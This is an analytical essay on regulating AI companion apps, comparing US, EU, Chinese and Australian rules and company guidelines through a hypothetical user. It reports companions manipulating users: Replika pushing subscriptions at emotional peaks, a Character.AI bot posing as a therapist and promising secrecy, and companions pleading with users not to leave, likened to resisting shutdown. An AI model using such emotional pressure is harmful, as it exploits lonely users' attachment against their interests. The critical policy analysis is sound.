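Most people with an AI partner already know that it is an AI system, so a notice disclosing this gives them no new information. Kirk and colleagues retell the story of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work for months on ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), a review of companion regulation, concludes that such notices are cheap and may help some users, but are unlikely to prevent problems that develop over time. Nora would learn more from a notice about the companion's aims, for example that it had looked only for reasons against the job.

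Limits on personalisation reduce how well the system can model its user. Since the measured effects of tailoring on persuasion are small, these limits may not protect users much, and they would remove the memory that many users value. A companion with no record of how lonely Nora was after her last move would also give her worse advice about the next one. It makes more sense to restrict how the provider may use what she discloses. The companion could bring up her father's illness when she wanted to talk about it, but the provider could not use it to decide when to make her an offer.

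Caps on message length or speed target persuasive skill directly. A slowed companion would probably still be more persuasive than ordinary people, though not more persuasive than champion debaters. A cap wouldn't prevent a one-line plea, and a companion could still give forty reasons in short messages over two weeks. Caps would also frustrate users who want long answers on unrelated matters, such as a tax form.

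Banning sales through the companion doesn't narrow any gap in ability, but it removes one of the provider's main reasons to exploit such gaps. Tests in a 2026 report by a Sciences Po law clinic and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, show how a narrow ban could fail. Over six weeks, testers posed as three vulnerable users, each on a different app, in conversations of about half an hour. Replika's companion drifted into a romance with one of these users, "Mark", while still in "friend" mode, the only free setting. When the conversation became most emotional or sexual, the app increasingly urged him to subscribe.

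The companion seemed to have no information about these prompts, so a rule that covered only its words would have missed them. A ban would have to cover everything the app offers during a conversation and the timing of each offer. Even then, a provider that charges by the month profits whenever its companion persuades someone to stay.

The tests can't rank the apps because each invented user tried only one. For example, Snapchat's My AI put little pressure on "Anna" to subscribe, but she was posing as a minor.

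A delay before large decisions gives persuasion time to fade. One night might have been enough for Nora to find out whether she really wanted the premium plan. But some of the effect can last for weeks, and a companion can renew it every evening. A delay helps only if the companion stops arguing in the meantime, and Nora's kept arguing about the job. An offer may also expire before the delay ends.

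Contact with other people gives the user reasons that the companion didn't select. A provider can encourage this contact but can't supply friends, and the users who need them most may have nobody to call. The companion can also undermine its own suggestion to seek help elsewhere. BEUC's "Maya" described domestic violence to a Character.AI bot that presented itself as a therapist. The bot suggested that she seek help from others, but it also offered itself as adequate support and promised to keep her secrets. Even good outside advice can fail, as it did with Ms Thorne.

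A rule against emotional appeals when users try to leave protects them at the point when their attachment gives the companion the most influence. Kirk and colleagues compare emotional tactics that discourage users from ending a relationship to an AI system resisting shutdown, a long-standing worry in AI safety. But the provider has other ways to bring people back. In the BEUC tests, Character.AI sent reminder emails after periods of inactivity. Even without emotional appeals, a user may stay because leaving would erase years of shared history unless she can take a copy.

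The rules on selling and leaving would not have helped Nora much with the job, but they look the most promising because they restrict the provider when its interests are most likely to conflict with the user's.

### The rules now in force

| Rule | What it covers | Notice that the partner is AI | Manipulation or dependence in adults | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, apparently including ChatGPT | If a reasonable person could be misled | No specific rule | No specific rule |
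| New York's companion law | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | At the start and every three hours | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | AI systems in general | Covered by a separate article | Bans manipulation and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, if significant harm is involved | No specific rule |
| China's Interim Measures | Services that offer ongoing emotional interaction | Always | Bans inducing dependence, and manipulating users into harmful decisions | Providers must stop on request and not obstruct |

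The two American laws followed the suicides of teenagers who had intense relationships with chatbots. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. They differ on general-purpose chatbots, which matters for people who drift into a romance with one. Fraser and colleagues point out that New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research, while California exempts only those used only for such purposes. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, also finds New York's definition narrower.

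California nearly went further. The bill, as the California Legislature (2025) summarised it in July 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. An earlier legislative analysis describes a ban on giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators dropped both provisions before the bill became law. The final law does almost nothing for Nora, because she isn't suicidal and no reasonable person would mistake an app sold as an AI partner for a human being.

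Laws in Oregon and Washington will take effect in January 2027. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the state laws address some manipulative tactics, including messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act fits Nora's situation more closely. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. BEUC explains that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind, so a provider couldn't avoid the prohibition just by claiming good intentions.

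The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. The European Commission's guidelines recognise psychological and financial harm, but an extra $60 a month is unlikely to count as significant. BEUC complains that the threshold in effect permits manipulation that causes less harm. Loneliness and grief are also not among the protected vulnerabilities, although BEUC thinks companion apps target lonely and grieving people.

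A high threshold for an outright ban is defensible if other laws deal with lesser manipulation. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices. But the usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and to make rational choices. Many people in love don't fit that description well. A different test applies to practices aimed at an identifiable vulnerable group, and it might help some users.

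China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are the only ones of the four to treat emotional dependence as a problem in its own right (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Providers may not cater to users so excessively that users become dependent and their real relationships are damaged, or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers must also remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use, and let them copy or delete their chat histories.

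When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the conversation. This rule would prohibit the plea that persuaded Nora to stay. The upgrade is a less clear case, because paying for a longer memory may be reasonable.

The ordinary fine for serious violations is at most 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. A provider could recover that by charging 250 users an extra $60 each for one month. But regulators can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which is a much stronger deterrent. According to Just Security, a weakness of the required safety assessments is that they don't treat emotional dependence as a separate category.

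Australia's online safety code, by contrast, mainly restricts harmful content and children's access to it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues consider it the most balanced of the approaches they compare, because industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. (One of the three researchers has an honorary advisory role with that regulator.) They also find that the code contains few measures about relationships, and they propose a general duty of care under which a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed a checklist.

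### Rules that companies write for themselves

OpenAI's guidelines address relationships in more depth than the American laws do. Fraser and colleagues examined the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec directs models to respect users' ties to other people and to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI also treats emotional reliance on the chatbot as a reason to intervene, as it does signs of mania or self-harm.

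Fraser and colleagues call this the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with risks that come from the relationship itself. They object that nobody outside OpenAI can enforce it or see how consistently the company applies it.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidelines around five values, including honesty, care and human agency. Under these guidelines, models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of this. This is hard to apply if a user instructs her AI partner to beg whenever she tries to leave, because the model has to judge whether that instruction still reflects what she values when she wants to go.

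Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This endorsement test is sensible for current systems, but it would offer little protection against a companion that could shape what its user endorsed.

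### The case against protecting Nora

Nora might object to nearly all of this. Adults are free to love people who are cleverer, richer or more persuasive than they are. If she had turned down the job because a charming boyfriend asked her to, her friends might have disapproved, but no regulator would have asked whether her attachment was healthy. Fraser and colleagues, who favour regulation, concede that people don't usually describe comparable attachments between humans as dependency. Nora could fairly ask why a year of daily conversation with software is treated as a risk factor when the same year with a man would be seen as devotion.

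She could add that many people benefit. Just Security cites a June 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA, in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it helpful. It also cites research in which even brief conversations with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. Fraser and colleagues report that companions often add to human relationships instead of replacing them, and support people through stress or loss.

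This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can find advice helpful without getting better, and relief after a short conversation may not last. The month-long trials of friendly AI found no measurable effect on emotional health. But a regulator who wants to restrict an adult's relationship for her own good should have evidence that the relationship harms her, and an average effect near zero is not such evidence. The case for intervening in a suicidal crisis is much stronger, since the harm is grave and a referral to a helpline barely inconveniences other users.

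Restrictions can also cause harm. In July 2026, users of the Chinese chatbots Doubao and Qwen lost the custom characters they had built, about ten days after the shutdown was announced. Some had modelled theirs on dead relatives. *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) quotes a woman from Tianjin who, mourning her "AI husband" of two years, wrote that "a string of code has given me the greatest emotional support". In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that some users still felt an "emotional void".

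China's rules did not require this outcome, since they prohibit virtual partners only for minors. Just Security describes companies that faced vague rules and removed the features most likely to cause trouble. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an industry observer who thought the companies might also be cutting a business with little commercial promise. Doubao let users export their conversations for three months before deleting them, which was better than nothing but did not restore the Tianjin woman's AI husband.

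Safeguards can also reduce users' privacy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an early draft of the Chinese rules instructed providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. Such a rule would be meant to protect Nora from a company that knows too much about her, but it would require the company to study her more closely.

### Protecting a choice without overriding it

The best reply to Nora is that a rule can protect how she makes a choice without making it for her. Election law keeps canvassers out of the polling booth, but voters can still vote for anyone on the ballot. Similarly, if the provider may not use the companion to sell to her or to plead with her when she tries to leave, Nora can still buy the premium plan or stay. These rules restrict the provider, whose freedom to pressure her isn't part of her autonomy. She could set other safeguards for herself, such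 as a delay before large purchases.

This reply doesn't justify shutting down the custom characters, which took the option away even from people who had chosen it carefully. It also doesn't favour one country's approach throughout. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "Embedding values and procedural defence"), contrasts American rules, which let users decide what form artificial intimacy takes except in extreme cases, with Chinese rules, which treat users as vulnerable and build social values into the design. Yet China's rule about leaving protects Nora's choice better than anything in California's law. China's rule against damaging users' real relationships comes closer to prescribing how she should live.

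The reply is harder to defend when the influence is part of what someone wants. Some users enjoy a jealous companion and may feel that one who says a polite goodbye doesn't care about them. A ban on pleading with users to stay removes something they chose. The provider could leave pleading off by default and let users turn it on, except while they are saying goodbye, but the companion might still persuade them to turn it on in an earlier conversation.

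Protecting the process also requires value judgments. Somebody has to decide how long a delay should last and how one-sided the companion's advice can be before it must disclose the bias. People who prize independence will set stricter limits than people who think lovers should influence each other. If a companion could make Nora glad of any of three lives, it isn't clear what a fair process would be.

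Finally, a good process doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose the companion says a plain goodbye, Nora spends a month without it and talks to her sister, and then she goes back, although the relationship still takes up most of her evenings. Anyone who wanted to stop her then couldn't justify it as only protecting how she decides. They would have to argue that the relationship is so bad for her that her decision shouldn't count, and the evidence on adults so far doesn't support that.
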